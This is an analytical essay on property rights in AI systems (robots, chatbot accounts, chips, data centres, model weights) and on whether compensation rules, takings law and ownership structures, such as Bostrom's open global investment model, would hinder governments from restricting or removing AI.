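# Property rights in AI systems as a barrier to collective restriction or removal

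## What can be owned in an AI system, and what restriction and removal mean

Property rights in AI systems are the legal rights that people, firms and public bodies hold over the devices, chips, buildings, land, software and trained-model files that make up these systems. Private people and firms hold most of these things, and the law protects owners against losing their property. A society or a group of states that wanted to restrict AI systems, or remove some of them, would therefore face owners who could object, sue or ask for compensation. How much the owners could delay such action depends on what they own and what the state wants to do with it.

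A *restriction* is a rule that limits making, selling, using or modifying a technology but lets owners keep what they have, such as a law that stops shops from selling household robots. *Removal* ends private possession or operation, either because owners surrender the technology, as when a law orders households to hand in their robots, or because someone destroys, disables or deletes it. Whether an AI system could itself own property is a separate question about legal personhood.

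### The parts of a robot and of a chatbot

NEO is a humanoid robot that the company 1X sells for household chores. A customer can buy one for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month, according to The Robot Report. The buyer gets a physical object, including the chips inside it, and the only way to copy it is to build another. The subscriber gets the same machine but holds only a subscription "to use the Robot", under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025). The terms limit both buyers and subscribers to personal, domestic use and forbid them to resell, so even a buyer isn't free to do whatever they like with the robot.

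A robot's software often comes under a separate licence. Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* (2025), which covers a brand of robot vacuum cleaner, separates the purchase of the machine from the software embedded in it. A buyer who rejects the licence may not use the software and can return the machine for a refund. The buyer owns the hardware and has permission to run the software it needs to work. NEO's owner depends on its maker for more than the initial software. According to The Robot Report, NEO gains abilities with each software update, and a remote 1X operator can guide it through chores it has not yet learned.

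A chatbot user owns much less. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, let the user "access and use" the service but not copy, lease or sell it, and they void any attempt to transfer rights under the agreement. OpenAI keeps all rights in the service. It may close an account if the user broke the terms, the law requires closure or the use could cause harm, and it may discontinue the service if it gives notice and refunds any unused prepayment. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* gives business customers a "non-exclusive right" to use the service for a fixed term.

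A ChatGPT account is probably not property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) distinguishes a narrow definition of property, limited to things someone can physically possess, from a broad one that includes any right that can pass to another person, such as a bank balance or a patent. The account fits neither definition. The user does own the output, at least as against OpenAI, but this may mean little, because Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright mostly does not cover what a model generates. If a government ordered the service to shut down, users would lose something they relied on and could claim little under the contract beyond the refund.

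The chatbot runs in a data centre, and large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips working together in one (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). An AI company may own those chips or rent them from a cloud provider, and someone else may own the building and the land. All of this is ordinary tangible property, which its holder cannot duplicate. Unlike chips, land cannot be moved to another jurisdiction. It normally lies within a state whose rules shape what rights its owner has, and what the owner does there affects the neighbours.

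The hardest part to classify is the *model weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how an AI model behaves. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a model as a small file that sets up the architecture and a much larger file that holds the weights. Anyone with both files and enough computing power can run the model. A company such as OpenAI keeps its weights on machines it owns or rents and lets customers send questions to the model. The weights file may be the company's most valuable asset, but American law doesn't give the company clear title to the numbers in it.

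Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, finds that no single intellectual property right covers an AI system, so lawyers have to assess each component separately. Copyright can protect code that a person wrote, but it is unlikely to protect weights, because a training process produces them. Patent law doesn't cover weights as bare numerical values, which fall outside the categories it accepts. As of mid-2026, no American court had squarely held that copyright covers weights.

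Henderson and Lemley reach the same view with a longer argument. The US Copyright Office asks whether a human exercised creative control over a work, and developers choose the training data and the method but not the individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are entirely functional. Courts do treat verbatim copying of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, as infringement, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code because a compiler produces object code from a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction is persuasive, but they describe their conclusion as likely rather than certain, and no court has ruled on it.

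The remaining option is trade secrecy, which protects information that has economic value because others do not generally know it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection lasts as long as the information stays secret, but it gives no claim against a rival who reaches the same result independently or by reverse engineering. A developer that publishes *open weights*, which anyone may download and run, loses this protection and has to rely on a licence. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that some of these licences forbid using the model to train a competitor. Henderson and Lemley doubt that there is anything to license, and when they wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. Meta sent takedown notices to unofficial hosts of its Llama model in 2023, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began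 to contest the notices. A downloaded model file may belong to nobody, even though the person who downloaded it owns the drive it is stored on.

Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing AI through chips on the fact that chips are tangible and people can be kept from using them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and many people can use them at once. But chips, the part of an AI system that a state can most easily find and control, are also the part that owners hold most securely under property law. Published weights have little legal protection, so a state that wanted to remove them might owe little compensation, but it could never be sure it had found every copy.

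### Ownership as a bundle of rights

In everyday speech a person either owns a thing or does not. Lawyers and philosophers often treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights, which several people can share out between them and which a legislature can cut back one at a time. The standard inventory is the work of A. M. Honoré, later Regius Professor of Civil Law at Oxford, whose life Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, outlines. Honoré's essay "Ownership" names eleven "standard incidents", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains as follows:

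1. The right to possess: exclusive physical control of the thing.
2. The right to use it personally, in open-ended ways.
3. The right to manage: to decide who else may use it, and how.
4. The right to the income from it.
5. The right to the capital: to consume, waste or destroy it.
6. The right to security: an immunity against others taking the ownership away.
7. Transmissibility: the owner can sell it or give it away.
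8. Absence of term: the ownership has no expiry date.
9. The prohibition on harmful use.
10. Liability to execution: the owner can lose the thing for unpaid debts.
11. Residuary character: when a lease or other lesser right runs out, the thing returns to the owner.

A household that buys a NEO gets most of the incidents on this list. It may keep the robot, decide who in the house gives it orders, and scrap it. 1X's terms restrict transmissibility and, by limiting the robot to domestic use, income. A subscriber gets use and day-to-day possession of the robot for as long as the payments continue, and 1X keeps the remaining rights. A ChatGPT user has a revocable right to use the system and hardly any of the other incidents.

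Two of the eleven incidents on Honoré's list are burdens on the owner, and the ninth, the duty not to use a thing harmfully, matters most here. Honoré treated this duty as part of ownership, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most later theorists do not. They agree that owners must not harm others with their property, but regard this as a duty everyone has, whether or not they own anything. The difference matters little to a regulator. On either view, the owner never had a right to use the thing harmfully, so a rule that forbids a plainly harmful use takes away no right the owner had. But many proposed AI rules rest on a risk of harm, sometimes a disputed one, from devices and models that have so far hurt nobody. An owner can fully accept the duty and still deny that it applies to their own robot or model.

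Philosophers also disagree about whether the bundle has a core. Bundle theory holds that property is whatever set of entitlements the law grants in a given case, with no prior idea of ownership behind it, so changing the law just changes the bundle. Critics answer that ownership is a real relation between a person and a thing, and that treating it as a collection of separable rights hides its importance for a free society. The critics have good evidence for movable objects. Honoré observed that owners of things like umbrellas hold the full set of incidents in many countries, and others have found the same for cars. Bundle theory fits airwaves, fishing rights and company shares better. AI systems include both kinds of property. A household robot is a movable object much like a car, and people will probably feel its loss as they would the loss of a car, whereas an account or a licence is a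 set of permissions created by contract.

### From registration to destruction

Governments often limit what owners may do with their property. In the United States, they do this mainly under the *police power*, each state's general power to protect health, safety and order, which lets it limit the use of property without paying the owner. Congress has no general police power, so it must base a national rule on a specific power, such as its power over interstate commerce. Zoning is a familiar use of the police power. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the owner of a building in a historic district may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not knock it down for a skyscraper, and the building remains private property. But a rule that burdens property heavily enough can become a *taking*, for which the government must pay.

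A government worried about an AI technology can take a range of measures, both within and beyond that power. The table lists them from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Example | Incidents of ownership it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owners report their AI chips to a public register | None directly; the owner loses privacy and may have to report each transfer |
| Limits on use | A law bars household robots from filming visitors, or bars training runs above a set size | Use and management; also income, where the forbidden use earned money |
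| Ban on new sales | Makers may sell no more robots of a certain type | The maker's income and power to sell; the existing owner's power to sell, if the ban extends to resale |
| Compulsory modification | Owners must accept a software lock, or a hardware limit on linking chips together | Use, capital and part of possession, because someone else decides what the thing can do |
| Compulsory relocation | A data centre must leave a residential district, or chips must move to an inspected site | Management and use; possession too, if another party guards the new site |
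| Surrender or destruction | Households hand in robots, or a company deletes its weights | Possession, capital, security and absence of term, and the remaining rights with them |

Several of these already have detailed proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, physical limits on the networking between chips, and hardware that would let an authority enforce rules remotely. They offer these as illustrations and disagree about which would be desirable. They also recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls on chips, which would exempt most household devices.

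As a rule, only surrender and destruction count as removal, and anything milder is restriction. But a measure's name does not determine which it is. A compulsory update that leaves a robot unable to move removes it, even though the owner keeps the hardware. So does a limit on use so broad that the owner may never switch the robot on.

The ranking also depends on which part of the system a measure affects. A ban on new sales is mild for people who already bought a robot, since they keep it. Subscribers in effect buy access again every month, so a ban on selling the service ends their use at the next renewal unless the law exempts current customers. Relocating chips is a nuisance for their owner but may ruin the owner of the site, who is left with a large, specially wired building and no tenant. Requiring people to surrender open weights achieves little, because a person can hand over one copy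 and keep another.

Restrictions can also add up until an owner has little control left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of the historic building that if public agencies controlled enough of the other decisions about it, the "owner" would really be a steward who carries out society's decisions. A data-centre operator could end up in that position while keeping all its chips, if it had to register its hardware, accept remote limits on it, clear each large training run with an agency and keep everything at an approved site. Each rule alone would be a restriction, but together they would leave the operator with the title, the electricity costs and whatever income the agency allowed.

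## Whether ownership gives a veto or only a price

Ownership of AI systems gives a veto if a government needs the owners' agreement to restrict the systems, but it only sets a price if the government can act without their agreement by paying them. A determined government can pay a price. Anyone who argues that property rights will block restriction therefore has to show either that owners hold a veto or that the price is more than a society would pay.

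### The argument in four premises

The argument that property blocks restriction depends on four premises:

1. AI capability sits in things that private people and firms own, such as chips, data centres, robots and model files.
2. The law protects owners against losing these things.
3. That protection makes restriction costly, in money, lawsuits and resistance, and the cost is high enough to stop a collective decision or delay it.
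4. The cost grows as owners and copies multiply, so a society that waits will find restriction harder.

Counting who owns what would test the first premise. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) knew of no frontier AI project run, at least publicly, by a national government or an international organisation. The premise fits chips and robots better than published weights, which may belong to nobody. Private ownership also does not always mean private control. Bostrom points out that the American government typically has no stake in the companies that make its weapons, yet it controls them more tightly than it controls most private firms. Its control comes from being their main customer and from its power to impose security clearances, export rules and priority orders.

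Statutes and court decisions would show whether the second premise holds. The remedy matters more than who wins, because the government can continue if a court only orders it to pay, but not if the court strikes down the rule. The economists Miceli and Segerson (2011) write in *Regulatory Takings* that American courts nearly always award compensation when the government seizes property but rarely when it only regulates.

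The third premise needs historical evidence. A case supports it if a legislature had resolved to act and then dropped, weakened or postponed the measure because of compensation claims or lawsuits, and counts against it if the legislature carried on, whether or not it paid. The cause is often hard to identify, since owners also vote and lobby, and a government that lacks the votes may cite the expense instead. The expense can be large. Miceli and Segerson report a 1997 estimate that American agencies would need $350–400 billion, in 1994 dollars, to compensate landowners for limits on developing wetlands. Many of those limits would probably not exist if the law required that payment, but the courts have generally not required it.

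A test of the fourth premise would compare restrictions that affected few owners with restrictions that affected many, and would measure compensation separately from enforcement. If a state pays the same amount for every household robot, the bill for a million robots is a thousand times the bill for a thousand, although more taxpayers may also be willing to share it. An extra copy of a model's published weights, by contrast, adds little or nothing to the compensation bill but a good deal to the work of finding every copy. The premise could therefore be right about enforcement and wrong about compensation.

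### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

Owners enjoy several kinds of legal protection, but the second premise is stated as if there were only one. The standard account comes from the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. When people's interests conflict, the law first has to decide whose interest prevails, and they call the winner's position an *entitlement*. For example, a company may be entitled to run a large model, or the public may be entitled to be free of the risk. The law then has to decide how to protect that entitlement.

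Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants an asset must buy it at a price the owner accepts. A start-up that wants a university's AI chips must offer to buy them, and the university may refuse any offer. Calabresi and Melamed describe the seller's position as a veto.

Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy property without the owner's consent if they pay a price set by a court or official. For example, a city can take the land under a data centre for a reservoir by *eminent domain*, the government's power to force a sale. An owner who thinks the site is worth twice the official price still cannot refuse to sell.

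*Inalienability* means that the law forbids a sale even if buyer and seller both want it, so it limits the owner as well as protecting the thing owned. One example would be a law against transferring the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen. Calabresi and Melamed defend such rules partly because a sale can harm third parties. If a great many people would be harmed, they cannot realistically join together to pay the seller not to sell, and sometimes nobody can put an acceptable monetary value on the harm. A ban may then be the most efficient answer.

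One object usually falls under several rules, depending on who wants it. The owner of a data centre can refuse to sell it to a competitor, but the state can still take it by paying market value, and export law may forbid the owner to sell its chips to a buyer abroad. Premise two yields a veto only if a property rule protects the owner against the government as well as against other private parties. Most ordinary property has no such protection against the government, which can take it by eminent domain. A right to payment does not by itself let an owner block a measure, though the owner can still defeat one that fails some other legal condition.

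Calabresi and Melamed worked out the possibilities for a factory that pollutes its neighbours. Their four rules carry over to a data centre whose generators disturb a nearby town:

| Rule | The law's position | Can the town stop the data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| One | The town may forbid the data centre | Yes, without paying; the owner would have to buy the town's consent |
| Two | The data centre may run but must pay for the damage | No, though the owner may close it if the damages exceed its profits |
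| Three | The data centre may run and owes nothing | Only if the owner accepts the town's offer |
| Four | The town may stop the data centre but must compensate the owner | Yes, at a price that an official or court sets |

Only rule three gives the owner a veto. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that earlier legal writers had overlooked rule four, because judges seldom impose it. To do so, a judge would have to work out who gains from the closure and how much each should pay. A legislature can do this more easily through taxes, so a society that wanted to stop an AI activity and compensate its owner would normally have to act through its legislature.

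The reason for having liability rules bears directly on the fourth premise. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million together, for a park on land that 1,000 people own in equal plots. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million together, so everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the $2 million difference, and if enough of them demand more than $10,000, the town gets no park. A government that needed every owner of a household robot to sell voluntarily would have the same problem, and each additional owner would make it worse. Under a liability rule, no single owner can refuse, so having more owners increases the total compensation and the number of valuations without adding vetoes.

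Compulsory purchase has its own problems. Officials usually pay market value, but an owner who says a thing is worth more may be telling the truth. Someone who relies on a robot to get dressed in the morning could value it far above its second-hand price. Buyers may also understate their interest. In the park example, some residents may claim that they hardly want a park, hoping that the others will pay for it. If several states agreed to remove a type of AI system and split the cost of compensating owners, each would be tempted to do the same.

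A weak penalty can also turn a ban into a price, this time in the owner's favour. Calabresi and Melamed argue that the penalty for theft has to exceed the value of the stolen goods, because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking first and paying later. An AI company that faced only a modest fine for a forbidden training run could treat the fine as a fee.

### The case for paying owners

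A government that can act without the owners' consent still has to decide whether to pay them. Robert Nozick gives one of the best-known moral arguments for payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he thought the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contract. Yet in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), even this strong defender of property rights allows people to prohibit an activity that might cause harm but has not yet done so. Under his principle of compensation, those who impose the ban to make themselves safer must compensate the people it disadvantages.

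Nozick's example is a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. The driver may never have had an accident, but driving is an ordinary part of most people's lives, and the ban leaves the driver worse off than everyone else. The people who gain the safety should make up that disadvantage, but they need not pay whatever the driver would have asked for giving up the car. Nozick did not mean the principle to cover someone who plays Russian roulette on unwilling strangers, or someone who wants to run an unusual and dangerous manufacturing process.

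These limits affect AI owners differently. A disabled person who must give up a care robot loses help with things that nearly everyone can do, and has a strong claim to something like the cost of a human carer. A company that must stop training an unusually powerful model looks more like the manufacturer, since hardly anyone else does this. The company could reply that its customers use the model for ordinary work, but that is a reason to compensate the customers rather than the company. Nozick's principle therefore puts a price on restriction but gives nobody a veto, and it entitles the largest companies to the least compensation.

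The legal scholar Frank Michelman gave a more calculating answer in a 1967 article that Miceli and Segerson call very influential. He compared three quantities:

- *Efficiency gains* are the benefits of a measure minus the losses it inflicts, in money.
- *Settlement costs* are the time, effort and resources it takes to agree on compensation and pay it, both for the present owners and for everyone else with a claim that officials could not easily tell apart from theirs.
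- *Demoralisation costs* are what follows if the government does not pay. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and also the production that a society loses when people who fear similar treatment work or invest less.

The compensation itself is not on the list, because it moves money from taxpayers to owners without using up any resources. A government that adopts a measure has to bear either the settlement costs or the demoralisation costs, and should choose the smaller. If even the smaller exceeds the efficiency gains, the government should drop the measure.

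For example, suppose that a ban on a type of household robot has efficiency gains of 50. The robots have serial numbers and a known price, so settlement costs are only 10, while refusing to pay the owners would cause demoralisation costs of 30. The government should pay, which leaves a net gain of 40. Now suppose that a ban on a chatbot has the same efficiency gains but affects millions of users, each with a small loss that is hard to value. Settlement costs are 40 and demoralisation costs are 5, so the government should not pay, which leaves a net gain of 45.

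Michelman had to explain why an uncompensated loss from a ban should discourage people more than an equal loss from an earthquake, for which no constitution requires compensation. He argued that people can get used to random misfortune and insure against it, but a majority acts on purpose and could target the same people again. He admitted that he was inferring this from existing practice and had not shown that people react this way. He also thought it useless to ask owners how demoralised they would be, since they would not know and would have a reason to exaggerate.

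Without a measurement, the claim for payment has to be judged by indirect signs. Michelman thought the claim is stronger if the loss is heavy, falls on a few people and is easy to value, and weaker if the losers had enough influence to win concessions while the law was being made. He thought it is also stronger if people can seriously doubt that the measure does more good than harm, because a government that pays shows that it believes in the benefits. Many proposed AI restrictions rest on risks that experts dispute, which strengthens the claim for payment. Household owners have a stronger claim than large AI companies because they have less influence over the law.

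### Overinvestment and the case against full payment

Michelman was mostly concerned with how owners react after a loss. But a promise of full compensation can also lead owners to make worse decisions beforehand, when a ban is only a possibility. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that if the chance of a taking does not depend on how owners use their land, it is efficient to pay nothing and inefficient to pay in full.

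Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a data centre that costs 100. The data centre will be worth 120 if the government allows it to run and 0 if the government bans it, and the chance of a ban is 0.3. Its expected value is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 0 = 84, which is 16 less than the cost, so the company should not build it. If the company expects no compensation for a ban, it will reach the same conclusion on its own.

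If the company is promised 120 in the event of a ban, it receives 120 whatever happens and makes a certain profit of 20, so it builds. Taxpayers face a 0.3 chance of paying 120, an expected cost of 36. Subtracting the company's profit leaves a combined expected loss of 16, the same as before.

| Payment promised if the government bans | Company's expected return | Expected profit after the cost of 100 | Does it build? | Expected cost to taxpayers if it builds |
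|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | −16 | No | 0 |
| 50 | 99 | −1 | No | 15 |
| 100 | 114 | 14 | Yes | 30 |
| 120 | 120 | 20 | Yes | 36 |

The company will build if the promised compensation exceeds about 53, so even refunding its construction costs is too generous. If the chance of a ban were below one in six, the data centre would be worth building without compensation.

In the general version, which Miceli and Segerson set out, an owner decides how much to invest. Let *x* be the investment, *V(x)* the value of the property if it stays in use, *p* the chance of a ban and *C(x)* the compensation. A prime mark stands for the extra value or compensation that one more dollar of investment brings. Society does best if owners invest until

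(1 − *p*)*V*′(*x*) = 1,

that is, until the last dollar adds just a dollar of expected value. An owner who expects compensation instead invests until

*pC*′(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*V*′(*x*) = 1.

The two conditions differ by the term *pC*′(*x*), which is zero if the payment does not rise with the investment. In this model, the harm comes from paying people more because they built more, not from the size of the payment. Suppose the government promised the company 120 if there were a ban, whether or not the company had built anything. The company would expect 36 if it did nothing and 20 if it built, so it would not build.

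No government is likely to pay for data centres that nobody built. It could get most of the benefit by compensating only for things people bought before a ban was in prospect, since a payment cannot encourage an investment already made. This is a reason to treat the existing owner of a robot more generously than a company that starts a data centre during a public debate about banning it. Later investors have often also paid less because of the threat. Suppose a finished data centre would be worth 120 without any threat of a ban. If it is sold when the chance of a ban is 0.3 and nobody expects compensation, a buyer will pay about 84. Paying that buyer 120 after a ban would give them a profit of 36, even though it was the seller who lost 36 when the threat became public.

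The result in favour of paying nothing depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI poorly. One is that the owner cannot affect the chance of a ban. Blume and colleagues found that once investors can influence the decision, neither full payment nor no payment is generally efficient. An owner who expects less than full payment has a reason to invest more, because a government will hesitate to destroy something valuable. In the data-centre example, suppose that a finished building with customers cuts the chance of a ban from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected value rises to 108, and the company builds without any promise of compensation. AI companies that expect regulation could try to become too valuable to restrict, and the fourth premise would then be true partly because of their efforts.

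Owners may also act early to avoid a restriction. Miceli and Segerson cite evidence that American landowners were more likely to cut their timber early if it stood near colonies of an endangered woodpecker, since a protected bird on the land could have stopped them from cutting it later. Owners who expect no compensation also have little reason to tell regulators what they have. In AI the risk is most serious with model weights, because a developer who fears a ban on publishing them can publish before it takes effect, and nobody can reverse the publication. It is uncertain whether compensation would prevent this, since some developers publish for reasons other than profit.

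Governments respond to incentives too. A government that ignores losses outside its own budget, which economists call fiscal illusion, will ban too much if it owes no compensation. Miceli and Segerson propose that the government compensate owners in full if the ban's benefit is smaller than the value it destroys, and otherwise pay nothing. This gives the government a reason to impose only worthwhile bans, and it gives owners, who expect no payment for those bans, a reason to invest with care. The rule would be hard to apply to AI because a court would have to estimate the benefit of preventing a harm that might never have happened, and people who disagree about the ban will disagree about that estimate.

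A different objection concerns the taxes that fund compensation. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, unlike Blume and colleagues, finds that the compensation rule has no effect on investment. It assumes that the owners who might receive compensation also pay the property taxes that fund it, so they lose in taxes what they gain in compensation. This assumption fails when a whole nation of taxpayers would compensate a handful of AI companies. A government could make it true, though, by charging each data centre a levy equal to its expected compensation. The company in the example would then pay 36 for a promise of 120, expect to lose 16, and not build. The levy would work like an insurance premium, giving owners who dislike risk a kind of cover that private firms generally do not sell. It would also require an official estimate of the chance of a ban, which few governments would want to publish.

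I think the arguments fit together better than their conclusions suggest.

Michelman worried about people who lose what they already have, while Blume and colleagues worried about people who have not yet invested. A government can compensate existing owners and announce early that it will not compensate anyone who invests later.

### Secure ownership as an aid to governance

Bostrom argues that secure ownership, treated so far as an obstacle or an expense, can make AI easier to govern. He proposes an "open global investment" model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by a host government, which would give up some of its present power to expropriate them. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom compares this model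 with a state-run effort like the Manhattan Project and with joint international projects, and tentatively finds it attractive.

He gives three main reasons. Property law and corporate law already exist and people broadly respect them, whereas a new international body could take years to set up. Wide shareholding would give powerful people a personal reason to defend the arrangement. And rival countries that could buy a share of the profits and votes would have less reason to race or sabotage the project.

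Bostrom wants to make expropriation as hard as possible. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and place data centres and weights in several countries. The host government could promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. It could still regulate the company by forbidding unsafe products or halting work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. On paper, his proposal makes removal by seizure very difficult but still allows restriction.

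That division is hard to maintain. A government that halted a company's main work for ten years would leave the shareholders with their shares but very little income, and Bostrom accepts that investors may fear de facto expropriation. Promises that covered a long halt would block the safety rules that the model is meant to allow, but without that protection investors would have much less security than the model is supposed to give them.

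Shareholding also creates political opposition to both nationalisation and bans, since a pension fund or foreign government that owns shares would lose just as much from either. Bostrom himself expects that a company could use fear of Chinese competition to fend off a shutdown, and that the support of wealthy and powerful investors would protect it further. Shareholders would suffer from an AI disaster like everyone else, so they might accept some limits. But the investors with the largest holdings would lose most from a precautionary ban and gain no more safety than anyone else.

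Secure ownership would also attract investment. In the data-centre example, a believable promise against loss was enough to make a bad investment look good, and Bostrom suggests that a favoured AGI company might be able to raise capital cheaply. This would be an advantage for someone who wants one well-supervised company to stay ahead, but a drawback for someone who wants less AI development.

The best support for Bostrom's view comes from the owners who cut their timber early. People who expect the state to take their property without payment have reason to hurry and to hide things, and an AI regulator needs them to do neither. This supports a promise to pay existing owners fairly if the state seizes their property, but not a promise to protect the value of their shares against regulation. Bostrom's own evidence is mostly comparisons, such as the one with multinational companies that bring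 in prominent local families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries where the rule of law is uncertain. That practice shows that companies think influential owners can restrain a government, and such owners could restrain a safety regulator too.

One of Bostrom's proposed defences for foreign investors against an American seizure could also be used directly to restrict AI. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the data centres by staying silent, but no single country could. A coalition could therefore halt the data centres for safety reasons without taking ownership of any chips, provided that the United States had first agreed to install the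 system.

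## When American law requires payment for a restriction

American governments may take private property, but the Constitution requires them to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment's *Takings Clause* reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation", and it binds states and cities as well as the federal government. It is what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said courts have no basis for blocking a taking if the owner has an adequate way to claim compensation.

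The clause therefore seldom gives AI owners a veto, and what matters is when they can demand the price. Courts decide this by asking, roughly in this order:

1. Is the thing property?
2. Has the government acquired it, or only limited what the owner may do with it?
3. If the government only limited its use, has the owner lost all its value?
4. If some value remains, is the burden still unfair under the three factors of *Penn Central*, a 1978 case about a New York railway station?
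5. Does an exception excuse the government from paying?

A judge who thinks an exception plainly applies may go straight to it.

### Property and acquisition

Chips, robots and buildings are plainly property. Secret model weights probably are too, because in 1984 the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause covers trade secrets. That ruling doesn't help a developer that has published its weights. Patents may fall outside the clause. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, cites a 2006 appeals ruling that patent holders have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

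Customers of an AI service have a weaker claim to compensation than its owner. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918. A customer sued because it had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. The Supreme Court refused compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A start-up that buys computing time could be refused compensation for the same reason if the government seized its supplier's chips.

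The next question is whether the government has acquired the property, and the answer often decides the case. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a New Deal programme that required them to set aside part of their crop to keep prices stable. The government could give those raisins to school lunch programmes or sell them outside the ordinary market, and growers kept only a claim to any remaining profit. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking requiring payment. It said the government must pay when it takes someone's car, just as when it takes their home, so the same rule would cover a household robot. The Court also accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much without being a physical taking.

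A government can have to pay even when it takes much less than the whole property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), New York required landlords to let a cable company attach wires and boxes to their buildings. The Court held that this permanent occupation was a taking, although the equipment took up very little space. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a California regulation let union organisers enter farms to meet workers for up to four thirty-day periods a year. The Court again required payment, because the state had taken the growers' right to keep people off their land.

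*TakeTok* (Marien 2024) recounts two cases from the Second World War that show how small the difference between acquiring property and regulating it can be. The government took possession of coal mines threatened by strikes, and the Supreme Court ordered compensation in *Pewee Coal* (1951). The government also forced gold mines to close so that their resources would go to copper mining, but in *Central Eureka* (1958) the Court found no taking because the government had not occupied the mines. The owner of a closed gold mine may well have lost more than the owner of a coal mine that kept working under government control. By the same logic, the government would be in a better legal position if it ordered a data centre to shut down than if it took over the data centre and ran it.

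### How much value the owner keeps

Until 1922, courts mostly applied the Takings Clause to seizures and physical damage. That year the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made coal companies leave coal in the ground to stop the surface from sinking. The Court said a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, but it gave no test for deciding when one does.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must compensate a landowner when a regulation takes away all economically beneficial use of the land, unless existing property or nuisance law already ruled out the forbidden use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later a new state law barred him from building houses on them. The trial court found that this made the lots worthless.

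The Court then remarked that owners of personal property, which means everything except land and buildings, have less protection. Because states have always controlled commerce closely, these owners should know that a new rule might make their goods worthless. The remark matters a great deal for AI, since chips and robots are personal property. But the Court said this was true at least where the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A shop's stock of robots fits that description, but the chips a data-centre company runs to earn money and the robot a household keeps for its help do not fit it well.

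The Court had already applied the lower standard in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). The government had banned traders from selling Native American artefacts that contained eagle feathers, even though the traders had acquired them lawfully before federal law protected the birds. The Court found no taking because the traders had lost only one of their property rights and could still keep the artefacts, give them away, or charge people to see them. Marien reads the case as one in which owners lost all economically viable use. That overstates the loss, because the Court mentioned admission charges to show that some use remained. The case is good authority for a ban on selling robots that lets owners keep them, but weaker authority for a ban on switching them on.

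Courts calculate the loss from a temporary ban differently. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency stopped nearly all building on certain land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a new plan. The landowners argued that they had lost every use of their land during that time. The Court rejected this argument because the loss had to be measured over the property's whole life, and land recovers its value when a ban ends.

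If the owner has lost less than everything, courts apply the *Penn Central* factors. New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station. The Court found no taking, because the owner could go on running the station and earning a reasonable return. It named three things to weigh:

- *Economic impact* is the share of the property's value that the owner has lost. Courts count the whole property and not just the part that the rule affects. A footnote in *Lucas* accepted that even an owner who loses 95 per cent might get nothing.
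- *Investment-backed expectations* concern what the owner could reasonably have expected when buying. Someone who joins a closely regulated industry should expect more regulation.
- *The character of the government's action* covers whether the measure resembles a seizure, whether it singles someone out, and what harm it prevents. Courts have never settled exactly what belongs here.

Many owners of personal property lose on the second factor. South Carolina had allowed video poker machines for decades before it banned them in 1999. A federal appeals court refused compensation to a company that ran them, reasoning that owners of personal property must anticipate new rules and that gambling is an especially contentious business. If courts treated AI the same way, a long public debate about banning a type of system would weaken the claims of everyone who invested during it.

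### Nuisance, emergency and other reasons not to pay

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas while beer was legal there. The state then banned making and selling alcohol, and his $10,000 brewery was worth no more than $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a ban on uses of property that a legislature has validly declared harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking.

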